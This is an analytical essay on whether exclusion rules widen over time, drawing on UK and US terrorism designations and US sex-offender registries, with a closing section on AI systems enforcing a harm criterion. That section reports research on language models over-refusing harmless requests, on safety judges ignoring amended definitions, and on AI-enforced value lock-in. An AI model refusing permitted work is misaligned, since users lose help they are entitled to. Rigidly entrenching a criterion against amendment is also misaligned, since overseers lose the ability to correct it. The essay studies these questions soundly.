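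Ammori's barrister told the Supreme Court that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and those only because of the property damage (The Times of Israel, *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company*, 2026). He said that no other group among the nearly 100 on the list had been banned solely for damaging property. But during a 2024 raid on an Elbit site, an activist hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine.

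The ban on Palestine Action came from a minister's decision to use a power in a way her predecessors had not. It did not need a new reading of the statute, which had mentioned serious damage to property for 25 years. The range of people who faced arrest widened more dramatically, as thousands sat in public squares with signs supporting the group. By June 2026 police had arrested more than 3,300 people and prosecutors had charged more than 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). None had been convicted, because the courts had put the cases on hold. HR NEWS, in *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity*, cites Home Office statistics showing over 3,600 arrests for the year to June, and a campaign group counted about 4,200 by early November.

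In February 2026 the High Court found the ban unlawful in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The three judges accepted that a few of the group's actions were terrorism, but held that their scale did not yet justify a ban and that ordinary criminal law could deal with them. They also thought that the Home Secretary had broken her own policy by treating the power to arrest the group's supporters as a reason for the ban. In their view, the policy existed to limit her power, and banning any group would bring this advantage.

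Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling in June, in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). They held that the minister could consider the practical benefits of a ban, and that she deserved a wide margin of respect because she had expert advice and answered to Parliament. They accepted that the ban might have a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to support the Palestinian cause, but decided that the group's secret cells, its escalating attacks and the risk to the public outweighed this. Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, concluded that ministers now had broad powers under a law that was already broad.

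The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November and had not ruled by 3 December, when a jury convicted eight activists of burglary and criminal damage over another raid. The convictions support the High Court's view that ordinary law can punish such raids. However, the trial ended nearly two and a half years after the raid, and the government had argued that the ban would stop attacks before they happened.

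People may still campaign for Palestinians and demonstrate against Elbit, but the ban punishes them for stating an opinion about the banned group, even if they have never damaged anything. If the sample rule worked this way, a community could lose its share for saying that a neighbouring community should have kept its own.

### American designations since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider drug cartels for the terrorist list. The State Department listed eight criminal groups that February, including the Sinaloa Cartel and MS-13, and has added others since. This is horizontal creep, because the list had consisted mainly of groups with political or religious aims. The statute's definition of terrorist activity excludes the use of weapons merely for personal monetary gain, and critics say this exclusion describes cartels exactly.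 The government can answer that cartels also assassinate officials and take hostages to coerce governments, which the definition covers.

The listings may revive the problem of duress. A Mexican farmer who pays a cartel so that it won't burn his orchard has now given money to a terrorist organisation, and could need a waiver if he later flees to the United States.

In September 2025 Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, as a "domestic terrorist organization". No American statute provides for such a designation, so membership did not become a crime, and the offence of supporting a listed foreign group does not apply. The order directs agencies to investigate and break up the movement's illegal operations and to pursue people who fund them. A presidential memorandum three days later described anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility to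 traditional views of the family as among the common motives for political violence.

That memorandum is the clearest support in either country for the stronger claim, because it links a security category to opinions that the president's supporters dislike. But it directs investigators and doesn't change what a court must find to convict. Prosecutors still have the 1994 offence, which doesn't depend on any list. In October 2025 they used it in a case over a shooting at an immigration detention centre in Texas, and described the defendants as part of an antifa cell.

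The US government can act against foreign groups more easily than domestic ones. The State Department designated four left-wing groups in Germany, Italy and Greece in November 2025. In August 2026 the government imposed sanctions on Palestine Action, a second pro-Palestinian group, and Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and websites to left-wing activists. In the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, officials accuse the collective of serving violent extremists, including the PKK, and deny that the United States punishes political speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many security experts consider the focus on the far left disproportionate.

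The official notice, OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026), lists Palestine Action as a "Specially Designated Global Terrorist", although some news reports said that the United States had made it a "foreign terrorist organization". The first status comes from a presidential order of 2001, and JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) explains that it is legally distinct from the second. An American who sends the group money can break sanctions law but does not commit the 1996 material-support offence that the Supreme Court considered in *Holder*.

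### Does a broad rule prevent violence?

Governments defend these laws on the ground that support frees up a group's money for other uses and lends the group legitimacy. The first argument depends on whether the help replaces something the group would have paid for itself. Suppose an armed group spends $60 million on clinics and $40 million on weapons, and a donor gives it $10 million for clinics. If the group cuts its own clinic spending by $10 million, it can spend $50 million on weapons. If it spends the gift on extra clinics, its weapons budget stays at $40 million. A free course on petitioning the UN releases money only if the group would otherwise have paid for one, which seems very unlikely.

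Some evidence suggests that listing groups as terrorist organizations reduces attacks. The political scientist Brian Phillips reported in 2019 that American listing was associated with fewer attacks by groups based in countries allied with the United States, but not by groups elsewhere. Allied governments are more likely to freeze accounts and arrest fundraisers, so this result supports the argument about money. It provides little evidence about whether teaching listed groups international law does any harm.

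The evidence on legitimacy gives more support to Breyer. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation studied 268 terrorist groups that had ended by 2006 and found that 43 percent ended by joining the political process, 40 percent through policing and 7 percent through military force. Sophie Haspeslagh's research on Colombia found that international terrorist listing made it harder to start peace talks with the FARC rebels. The PKK announced in 2025 that it would disarm and dissolve. Nobody knows whether American training would have brought this about sooner, but the idea of teaching such a group to use peaceful methods was not absurd.

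Broad rules can also harm people who have nothing to do with either side. When famine struck Somalia in 2011, some aid agencies feared prosecution if food reached areas controlled by al-Shabaab, a listed group. The United States relaxed its restrictions that August, after the famine had begun. The American rules were only one of several obstacles, since al-Shabaab had expelled many agencies. The concern about diverted money was also reasonable, because the group did tax aid.

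There is no good evidence yet on the effects of the ban on Palestine Action. The number of arrests doesn't show whether the ban has reduced raids, and many of the people who held signs may have been defending free speech more than the group. Researchers could compare monthly attacks on Elbit and its suppliers before and after July 2025 and check whether activists continued under other names.

### Who widened the rules and who narrowed them

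The table lists the main steps in both countries. It leaves out routine additions to the lists and removals from them.

| Year | Step | Who took it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| 1996 | Any support for a listed foreign group becomes a crime | Congress | Wider |
| 2001 | Expert advice counts as support, and unlisted groups count in immigration law | Congress | Wider |
| 2004 | Tighter definitions and proof of knowledge | Congress | Mostly narrower |
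| 2005 | Immigration bar extended | Congress | Wider |
| 2006–2014 | Waivers for refugees | Government and Congress | Narrower |
| 2010 | *Holder* | Supreme Court | Unchanged |
| 2025 | Cartels listed | President and State Department | Wider |
| 2025–2026 | Measures against left-wing movements | President, State Department and Treasury | Wider |
| **Britain** | | | |
| 2000 | Serious property damage included | Parliament | Wider |
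| 2006 | International organisations and glorification added | Parliament | Wider |
| 2008 | Racial causes added | Parliament | Wider |
| 2013 | *Gul* | Supreme Court | Unchanged |
| 2016 | *Miranda* | Court of Appeal | Narrower |
| 2019 | Reckless expressions of support become a crime | Parliament | Wider |
| 2025 | Palestine Action banned | Home Secretary and Parliament | Wider |
| 2026 | Ban ruled unlawful, then lawful | High Court, Court of Appeal | Unchanged so far |

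Ten of the 16 steps widened the rules, and legislators or ministers took all ten. Courts took only one of the three steps that narrowed them. The numbers depend on how one divides the steps, and the steps differ in importance. For example, making it a crime to advise a listed group matters much more than adding the word "racial" to a definition. Still, only a very different selection of steps would make widening and narrowing look equally common. Over these three decades, terrorism law in both countries fits the ratchet better than the view that rules have no general tendency to grow.

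Periodic renewal votes don't seem to be much of a remedy. Britain's earlier terrorism laws, from 1974, were temporary, but Parliament kept renewing them until it replaced them with a permanent law.

Courts have sometimes enforced the legal limits on which groups a government can list as terrorist. In 2007 a British tribunal ordered the Home Secretary to take the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that had given up violence, off Britain's list, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the government challenge the order. In 2012 an American court gave the State Department four months to decide whether to keep the same group on its own list, and the department removed it. Independent judges in Britain also made the government publicly justify its ban on Palestine Action, while Russian courts did not require this of their government for its ban on the Jehovah's Witnesses.

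The judges in *Miranda* were interpreting a statute, which courts regard as their own job. The judges in *Gul* were also interpreting a statute, but they thought its wording too clear to narrow. In *Holder* and the Palestine Action appeal, much depended on how dangerous a group was or might become, and the judges largely left that to the government. A tribunal that applied the sample rule would have to predict what a value system "requires" and how much suffering would follow. If only the enforcement office had inspectors and experts, even an independent tribunal would probably defer to the office. The drafters could give the tribunal its own investigators and make the office prove what a group intends to do.

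## Sex-offender registration in the United States

Thousands of people risked arrest to support Palestine Action. Hardly anyone would do that for people convicted of sex crimes, and few people dispute that rape and child abuse cause severe harm. If rules stop expanding because the people they threaten resist, laws on sex offenders should have expanded further than most.

A registration law requires people convicted of sex crimes to give the police their address and other details after they leave prison. A notification law makes those details public. Some states had registers long before Congress acted on the issue. California started one in 1947. Washington's 1990 law applied to adults and juveniles convicted of any sex offence, according to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy.

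### Three federal laws

The main federal laws are named after murdered children. Jacob Wetterling was 11 when a masked man abducted him in Minnesota in 1989. Megan Kanka was seven when a neighbour killed her in New Jersey in 1994. Her parents didn't know he had two earlier convictions for sex crimes against girls. Adam Walsh was six when someone took him from a Florida department store in 1981.

The table compares what the three laws required states to do. The periods for the 1994 law come from the SMART Office's *Federal Sex Offender Legislation*, a summary by the Justice Department office that oversees registration.

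| Law | Offences | Period | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetterling Act (1994) | Violent sex crimes, and kidnapping or sexual crimes against children | Ten years, or life after a violent sex crime | Confirm an address every year, or every three months for those registered for life |
| Megan's Law (1996) | No change | No change | States must release information that the public needs for its protection |
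| Adam Walsh Act (2006) | Nearly all sex offences, including some by juveniles aged 14 or over | 15 years, 25 years or life, depending on the crime | Report in person every year, six months or three months, with details of home, job, school and vehicle |

The 1994 act let states release details about registered offenders but didn't require them to. Megan's Law did, which made public what had been mainly a police file. Both houses of Congress later passed the Adam Walsh Act by unanimous voice vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act* explains that states that did not conform risked losing 10 percent of a federal grant. Many states accepted the loss, partly because conforming would have cost more, and fewer than half have fully met the federal standards.

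### Milder cases and heavier burdens

Congress tried to keep some teenage couples off the registers. The 1994 act left out conduct that was criminal only because of the victim's age if the offender was 18 or younger. The 2006 act exempts consensual sex if the younger person was at least 13 and the other was no more than four years older. But these were minimum standards, and states could go further. In 2007 Human Rights Watch counted at least 28 states that required registration for some consensual sex between teenagers, and 13 that required it for urinating in public, though two of those 13 did so only if a child could see. It is unclear how often states registered people for public urination.

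Wendy Whitaker was 17 when she performed oral sex on a high school classmate in Georgia a few weeks before his sixteenth birthday. She pleaded guilty to sodomy and went on the state's register. Years later, officials told her to leave the house she shared with her husband because it was too close to a church that provided childcare.

The federal laws did not limit where registrants could live. Michigan's lawyers told the Supreme Court in the *Doe v. Snyder supplemental brief* (2017) that 20 other states also had such limits. In Miami, the limits left so few legal addresses that dozens of registrants camped under a causeway bridge between 2007 and 2010.

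Registration also spread to other crimes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sex Offender Registries Have Virtually No Effect on Public Safety* reports that a few states adopted registers for methamphetamine offences.

American registers held about 277,000 people in 1998, 386,000 in 2001, 740,000 in 2011 and more than 900,000 in 2018. The later totals include people in prison and some people counted in two states. The rise also overstates how much the category widened, because people joined the registers much faster than they left. If 25,000 people join every year and the list of offences never changes, a register levels off at 250,000 when each person stays for ten years and at a million when each stays for 40.

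The category of sex offender expanded to include milder cases, which is vertical creep, and the consequences of being in it became heavier. The consequences of an exclusion rule could also become heavier even if "severe suffering" kept the meaning its drafters gave it.

### "Not punishment"

The US Constitution forbids legislators to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Alaska passed its registration law in 1994, four years after the two men who challenged it had left prison. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Alaska could still require them to register, because registration was a civil measure to protect the public.

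Justice Kennedy reasoned that Alaska's legislators had meant the law as regulation, and that only the clearest proof could show that its effects made it a punishment. He compared looking someone up on the state's website to visiting an archive of criminal records. *Court upholds validity of sex offender registry laws* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003) quotes him as writing that American law does not treat the "dissemination of truthful information in furtherance of a legitimate governmental objective" as punishment. He also noted that people on Alaska's register could live and work where they liked.

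Justice Ginsburg noted in her dissent that another court had found one of the men a very low risk and had given him custody of his daughter. Nothing he did could shorten his time on the register. In a companion case from Connecticut, the Court held that states need not give people a hearing on whether they are still dangerous (Doyle, 2003, *Sexual Offender Registration Acts*). Connecticut listed people for their convictions alone, so their present dangerousness was legally irrelevant.

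Together, these rulings removed much of the usual restraint on penal laws. Legislators could add duties for people already on the registry without a new trial or sentence, so each amendment could affect tens of thousands of people at once. Defendants also had a much weaker claim to protections such as the rule of lenity.

The Court also relied on a doubtful claim. Kennedy called the risk that sex offenders will reoffend "frightening and high", quoting his own opinion from a year earlier, which had cited a rate of up to 80 percent for untreated offenders. In 2015 Ira and Tara Ellman traced that figure to a 1986 magazine article by a counsellor who gave no data for it. The Justice Department followed 9,691 male sex offenders released from prison in 1994 and found that police rearrested 5.3 percent of them for another sex crime within three years. The true rate of reoffending was higher, because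 many sex crimes never lead to an arrest, but this did not justify treating everybody on a register as a probable repeat offender.

Michigan's legislators repeatedly expanded the state's sex-offender registration law. In 2006 they barred people on the register from living, working or loitering within 1,000 feet of a school. In 2011 they sorted people into three tiers according to their crimes and made them report many changes, such as a new car or email address, in person within days. One man who sued over the law was on the register for a kidnapping during his 1990 robbery of a McDonald's, although the kidnapping had involved nothing sexual.

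In *Does, et al. v. Snyder, et al* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that the 2006 and 2011 amendments to Michigan's registration law were punishment, so the state could not apply them to older crimes. The judges thought the school zones resembled banishment and the reporting duties resembled parole. They distinguished Alaska's law as much less burdensome, and they saw little evidence that Michigan's version prevented crime. Alice Batchelder, who wrote the opinion, was one of the country's leading conservative judges, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The Supreme Court declined to hear Michigan's appeal.

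Several state courts had already reached similar conclusions, and the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Michigan sex offender registration amendments held unconstitutional* reproduces the Sixth Circuit's list of them. The list includes Alaska's supreme court, which found in 2008 that the state constitution barred retroactive use of the law upheld in *Smith*. But the question is close enough for the outcome to depend on which judges hear the case. In 2016 the Kansas Supreme Court ruled that registration was punishment, then overruled that decision the same day in another case heard by a slightly different group of judges.

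### Do the registers work?

The best-known study, Prescott and Rockoff's *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011), separated a register's effect on the people listed from its effect on everyone else. It analysed 328,260 sex offences reported to the police in 15 states and distinguished the two effects by when they appeared. A register that covers only new convictions is empty on its first day, so any immediate effect must come from people who are not on it and want to stay off. Effects that grow as the register fills can come from the people on it.

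They found that registration without publicity reduced crime. Reported sex offences fell by about 1.1 percent for each additional person on the register per 10,000 residents. The reduction was in crimes against people the offender knew, such as neighbours and acquaintances, with no sign of a reduction in crimes by strangers.

Publicity had two opposite effects. If *r* is the number of people on the register per 10,000 residents, adding a notification law changed the yearly number of reported offences per 10,000 residents by about

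−1.17 + 0.082*r*.

The first term is a reduction of almost 13 percent, apparently because the threat of exposure deterred people who weren't yet on the register. The second term suggests that registrants became more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they couldn't find work or housing and had less to lose. The two effects cancel out when *r* is about 14. The average in the data was 16, so by this estimate publicity was already doing no good in a typical state. By 2026 Michigan had about 43 registrants per 10,000 residents, although a straight-line estimate may not hold that far from the average.

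These results are somewhat uncertain, because the estimated deterrent effect fell by more than half when Prescott and Rockoff allowed for a separate trend in each state. Publicity may also make families less willing to report a father or brother, which would reduce reported offences without making any child safer.

Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, used three other kinds of data. Offence rates did not fall after states introduced registers. Among people released from prison in 1994, those who had to register were no less likely to be arrested again than those who didn't. Agan also compared neighbourhoods in Washington, D.C., with more and fewer registered residents, and found that knowing where those residents lived was of little use in predicting where sex crimes would happen.

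Later reviews mostly agree. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, combined 18 studies of 474,640 people and found no significant effect on reoffending. An alternative calculation that gave large studies more weight put the odds of another sex offence about 7 percent higher under these laws and the odds of other offences about 22 percent lower. Flattery and Noel (2020) reviewed 27 publications and called the findings "indeterminate". Agan and Prescott (2021), in *Offenders and SORN Laws*, found "virtually no evidence" that the laws made the public safer. They allowed that a register only the police can see might reduce reoffending, but no American jurisdiction now limits its register to the police.

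Americans had learned how common child abuse was, which could support the view that widening is mostly moral learning. But it doesn't explain why legislators kept adding burdens that did not seem to protect children. Danny Heinrich, who confessed in 2016 to killing Jacob Wetterling, had no earlier conviction for a sex crime, so no register would have listed him. Jacob's mother, Patty, had campaigned for the 1994 act but later said that such laws had gone too far.

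### Registers that shrank

Until 2021, California required nearly everyone on its register to stay on it for life. It then introduced tiers of 10 years, 20 years and life, and people in the lower two tiers can ask a court to remove them once their time is up. The Los Angeles district attorney supported the change because a register of about 100,000 people was too large for the police to use well. California narrowed the rule because it was hard to run, as Volokh thought could happen.

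A 2021 federal rule required people to register under federal law even if their state no longer let them, and those who didn't faced up to ten years in prison. Billings (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Delivers Due Process Win Against DOJ Registry Overreach* that a judge has permanently barred such prosecutions in California. One of the men who sued had served 60 days in jail for a misdemeanour 21 years before.

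The largest contraction came from reclassifying registration as punishment, which Michigan's supreme court did in *People v. Kardasz* (2025). In September 2026, the court ruled unanimously that the state could not use its current law to extend registration for crimes committed before July 2011. Two days later, police removed more than 20,000 of the 43,000 people on the register, according to Michigan Public's *More than 20,000 removed from state sex offender registry per court order* (2026). Their original terms would already have ended, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan Sex Offender Registry removes 20,000 names after state supreme court ruling* (2026). In WOWO's *Michigan prosecutor says Supreme Court ruling could make communities less safe*, a county prosecutor said the decision worried him.

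Two other rulings narrowed Michigan's law. In July, the same court struck down a provision that let judges register people for any new felony if they had committed a sex crime before the law took effect (Lowrey (2026), in *Mich. Justices Bar SORA Provision For Non-Sex Crimes*). In November, the Sixth Circuit held that people convicted in other states must be able to contest their place on the register (Quinlan (2026), in *6th Circ. Backs Due Process Win In Michigan Registry Suit*).

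### An exclusion rule presented as a safeguard

This growth came mostly from legislators who gained votes by being harsh on crimes that everyone hates, and who met almost no opposition. They had nothing against people like Wendy Whitaker. Dislike of people's opinions played little part, though there were exceptions involving disliked groups, such as the gay men convicted of consensual sex who were included in California's early register. The history supports the claim that narrow rules grow, but not the stronger claim that they grow to cover what their makers dislike.

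It is harder to say how much of the growth the non-penal label caused. In Michigan, nearly half the people on the register were there because the state had extended their terms after the crime, which would have been unlawful if registration counted as punishment. The rest stayed on the register, so calling a burden punishment does not stop legislators from imposing it on future offenders. Researchers could compare states whose courts called registration punishment early on, such as Maine and Oklahoma, with similar states whose courts did not, and count the duties that legislators added over the next ten years.

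The sample rule's drafters would probably call it a safeguard for captives, not a punishment for torturers. Suppose they do, and a community loses its share because it tortured people. Ten years later, legislators forbid the community to trade, and after another ten they make its members report every visitor. Each measure sounds protective, and a court that reasoned as the justices did in *Smith* might uphold them all. The community's grandchildren would then live under all three measures, although they have never tortured anyone.

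The drafters could prevent some of this by treating any loss imposed because of harm as a punishment, whatever officials call it. New burdens would then apply only to later conduct, and a group could not lose anything without a hearing on what it had done. If the rule is meant to protect people, officials should also have to show regularly that the group is still dangerous and that excluding it still protects someone.

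Such reviews are useful only if a group can get its share back. Michigan could delete 20,000 names in two days, but a galaxy that other people have settled for fifty years would be very hard to return. The drafters could have a trustee hold the share unused for a long period before anyone else received it.

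## Would AI systems widen, freeze or hold a harm criterion?

No human office could inspect distant galaxies for thousands of years, so people who adopted the sample rule would probably leave much of its enforcement to AI systems. Those systems would have to decide what counts as "severe suffering". Their threshold could fall, as human officials' would if the ratchet argument is right. It could freeze, so that the systems kept applying their original criterion even after people gave them a good reason to change it. Or it could hold, changing when someone with authority amended the rule but not when only the mix of cases changed.

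Language models already apply harm criteria. They refuse some requests, and developers use other models, called judges, to grade whether a request or an answer is safe.

### Learning a threshold from people

A language model learns much of its criterion from people who label examples as harmful or acceptable. These people differ in how broadly they define harm, so the model's threshold depends on whom the developer hires. Using ten copies of the model would not correct for this, because they share the same threshold and the same mistakes, while the differing thresholds of ten people on a tribunal partly offset one another.

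Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe prompts in a test called XSTest. Those prompts include a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a computer program.

Over-refusal has become much less common since then. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected answers from current models in August 2026 and found that they hardly ever refused the prompts in the older over-refusal tests. Some providers also run filters that can block a prompt regardless of how the model would have answered it, and Jordan recorded those blocks separately. So even if a model applies a sensible concept of harm, its provider's filter could apply a much broader one.

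The models still refused some requests, but not whole subjects. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests.

Developers have reduced over-refusal partly by training against it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering harmless prompts. On its five-point scale of refusals, the worst grade goes to a model that "refuses even safe adjacent requests". The ratchet works only if widening is more likely than narrowing at each review, and these developers had a commercial reason to narrow, since customers complain when a model won't help them. An enforcement office would hear few such complaints from communities that had already lost their shares.

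The people who grade a model's work can also change their criteria as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people with programming experience graded a model's attempts to pick out the names in social media posts. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass an output if most of the items in it were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

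New criteria made more outputs count as bad, but the looser standard for proper nouns made fewer count, so the changes didn't all widen the definition of a bad output. The task also had no moral content. But a developer who retrained an AI judge on such grades would build the changes into it without anyone having decided to make them.

AI might affect the ratchet most by increasing the number of reviews. In the ratchet example with the smaller bias, 50 reviews lowered the threshold by 4 points on average. A developer who retrained the enforcement system every month would carry out 600 reviews in 50 years. The threshold would then fall by about 48 points on average, from 90 to 42. That is below the 50 assigned to shunning, so communities that shun would lose their shares. This assumes that each retraining has the same small bias as a human review, which nobody has measured.

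### When people learn from the model

People might notice that an AI system's concept of suffering had become too broad, unless they had learned their own concept from the same system. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this problem mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. People estimate a quantity from their own observations and from what an AI tells them, while the AI bases its estimate partly on people's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

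Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*. A round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the borrowed confidence by *nab*. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and only about 1.5 percent of the original confidence remains after 20 round trips. With both weights at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and the confidence grows 45-fold over the same number of trips. New observations add evidence only at a steady rate, so the borrowed confidence eventually outweighs them. The group therefore becomes certain of a false value that depends on what its members happened to observe early.

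A large population would exceed the critical value of 1 even with very small weights, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust others' opinions less as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. On each of the four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the range.

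The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

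A loss of variety doesn't favour broad concepts over narrow ones. People could become certain that shunning is severe suffering or equally certain that it isn't. Either way, a tribunal that checked its AI system's verdicts against public opinion might only be comparing them with opinions the system had shaped.

### Judges that ignore a new definition

Today's model judges seem more likely to freeze a harm criterion than to let it drift. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. When the judges were given extra information about prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, such as an explanation of a slang term, their verdicts stayed the same on more than 70 percent of the prompts. That wasn't necessarily a fault, because the information didn't change the right answer and most judges could probably interpret the terms already.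 Explanations improved the verdicts somewhat when English prompts contained expressions newer than the judges' training.

In another test, closer to amending a law, Alloula and colleagues gave the judges new definitions of "unsafe". One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other deliberately widened the term to cover any mention of a sensitive topic, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but they changed only about 5 percent. They also did about as well with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they relied mostly on what they had learned in training.

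The word "unsafe" seems to have been part of the problem. When Alloula and colleagues kept the new definitions but renamed the two categories "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they could apply the definitions better than their first answers suggested.

For the sample rule, this rigidity could block both bad and good amendments. If legislators replaced "severe" with "serious", a frozen judge might continue to exclude only torturers. If they added digital minds to the rule, it might continue to ignore them. The frozen criterion would also come from the developer rather than the drafters. A model that had learned in training to treat harsh beatings as severe might exclude harsh parents from the start, even if the drafters' definition left them out.

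Checking a model's judgment against another company's model might not help much. Alloula and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories, so their models may overlook similar harms.

### Enforcing a rule for a million years

These judges are rigid only until developers replace them, because a new model may have a different threshold for harm. To preserve a criterion for much longer, people would have to keep the old model or check that each new one gave the same verdicts.

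Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible for an institution to preserve its founders' values for a very long time. The institution could store the values digitally in many places and repair damaged copies by comparing them with the others. Because a text can be ambiguous, the founders could also store AI systems or simulated human minds that understood what they meant, for later officials to consult in hard cases. If an AI system enforcing the rules began to drift, others could detect this and restore it from an earlier copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought such an institution could pursue its original aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no outside power stopped it.

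Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement, in which people give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the power to do it. Both proposals depend on AI systems that reliably follow a written text, but the judges in Alloula and colleagues' tests could not reliably apply a new definition of a single word.

An institution of this kind would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If American psychiatrists had been able to build one in 1952, it might still classify homosexuality as a mental disorder, no matter how many gay people were content with their lives. The sample rule's drafters could make an equally serious mistake about which "beings" can suffer, and digital minds might then be tortured for as long as the institution lasted.

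Whether freezing a rule is better than reviewing it depends on how often reviewers correct mistakes and how often they introduce new ones. Suppose that in each century, reviewers correct a wrong classification with probability 0.10 and spoil a right one with probability 0.01. In the long run, the share of classifications that are right settles at

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91 percent.

A frozen rule keeps its original accuracy. If the drafters classified 80 percent of practices correctly, review would eventually be more accurate than freezing, but if they classified 95 percent correctly, it would eventually be less accurate. People who think that widening is mostly moral learning expect review to be much more likely to correct mistakes than to introduce new ones. If the two were equally likely, accuracy under review would eventually approach 50 percent, however accurate the original rule was.

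Consulting the founders' stored minds wouldn't have to freeze the rule completely. Officials could tell a stored drafter what researchers had since learned about shunned children and ask her to judge the case again. She might change her verdict for a good reason, but officials could also influence her by choosing which facts to tell her.

### When clear cases become rare

To hold its criterion, an AI judge would also have to avoid widening it when clear cases become rare, as many people do. A model can't react to such a change if it processes each case separately, keeps no memory of earlier cases and is never retrained. But it might react if it learned from its cases or processed many of them together.

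Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent network, which carries some memory from one input to the next, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into high and low categories. High numbers were as common as low ones in the first half of the training data but much rarer in the second half. The network then sorted 999 new numbers without feedback, while high numbers were still rare. It correctly labelled only 61 percent of the high numbers, although 99 percent of the numbers it labelled high were high. Albrecht and Spektor concluded that the network had shifted towards favouring the common category, the opposite direction to people.

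The network may not have shifted much, however. Albrecht and Spektor describe a labelling formula that is partly random near the midpoint, so some numbers slightly below 0.5 count as high. This formula would put about 155 of the 999 test numbers in the rare category, close to the 161 they report, whereas a strict cutoff at 0.5 would put about 100 there. A judge who always drew the line at 0.5 would find about 60 percent of the numbers the formula labels as rare, almost exactly the share the network found. If the test used this formula, the result is better evidence that the network held its threshold than that it became stricter.

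Either way, the result is weak evidence about how an AI tribunal would behave. The network had a single memory unit and learned from labels the researchers supplied. People also tend to become stricter when they learn the right answers, but nobody could supply such answers for "severe suffering". Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave as people do.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three language models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. When the models judged one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many as harmful. In a collection where 38 percent of the sentences were hate speech, two of the models flagged about 70 percent. When Llama 3 judged long lists of sentences, the number it flagged was closer to the true number. It also found a larger share of the harmful sentences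 in lists where harm was more common.

Llama 3 therefore missed a larger share of harmful sentences when harm was rare, as people do when they search for rare targets. But the researchers treated every sentence as either harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't show where the model would place borderline cases. The share of harmful sentences also varied between lists rather than over time. Llama 3 may have overlooked isolated sentences, since it also missed more harmful sentences in longer lists. An AI reading thousands of reports together for a tribunal might likewise miss the only one that described torture.

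### Systems that look up current usage

Developers can also deliberately build a system that follows changes in language. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, did this for Chinese internet slang. Some Chinese speakers, for example, now use "Android" as an insult for people they look down on. They compiled a list of 974 such terms, and counted a term as toxic if the first page of search results showed people using it in a toxic way. Cui and colleagues then trained a model to search the web for terms that might have new meanings. It detected 93 percent of the toxic sentences in a test of new slang, compared with 62 percent for the same model without the search tool and training.

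This system learns what new expressions mean, which differs from deciding that milder insults now count as toxic. A tribunal could easily confuse the two. Looking up a word used in evidence, such as "Android", helps a judge understand the evidence, but looking up a term in the rule, such as "severe suffering", may lead the judge to apply a different rule. A campaign group could then widen the rule without persuading any legislators, by getting its own definition onto the first page of search results. The drafters could fix the meaning of the rule's own words while letting the AI search for facts and for the meaning of words in testimony.

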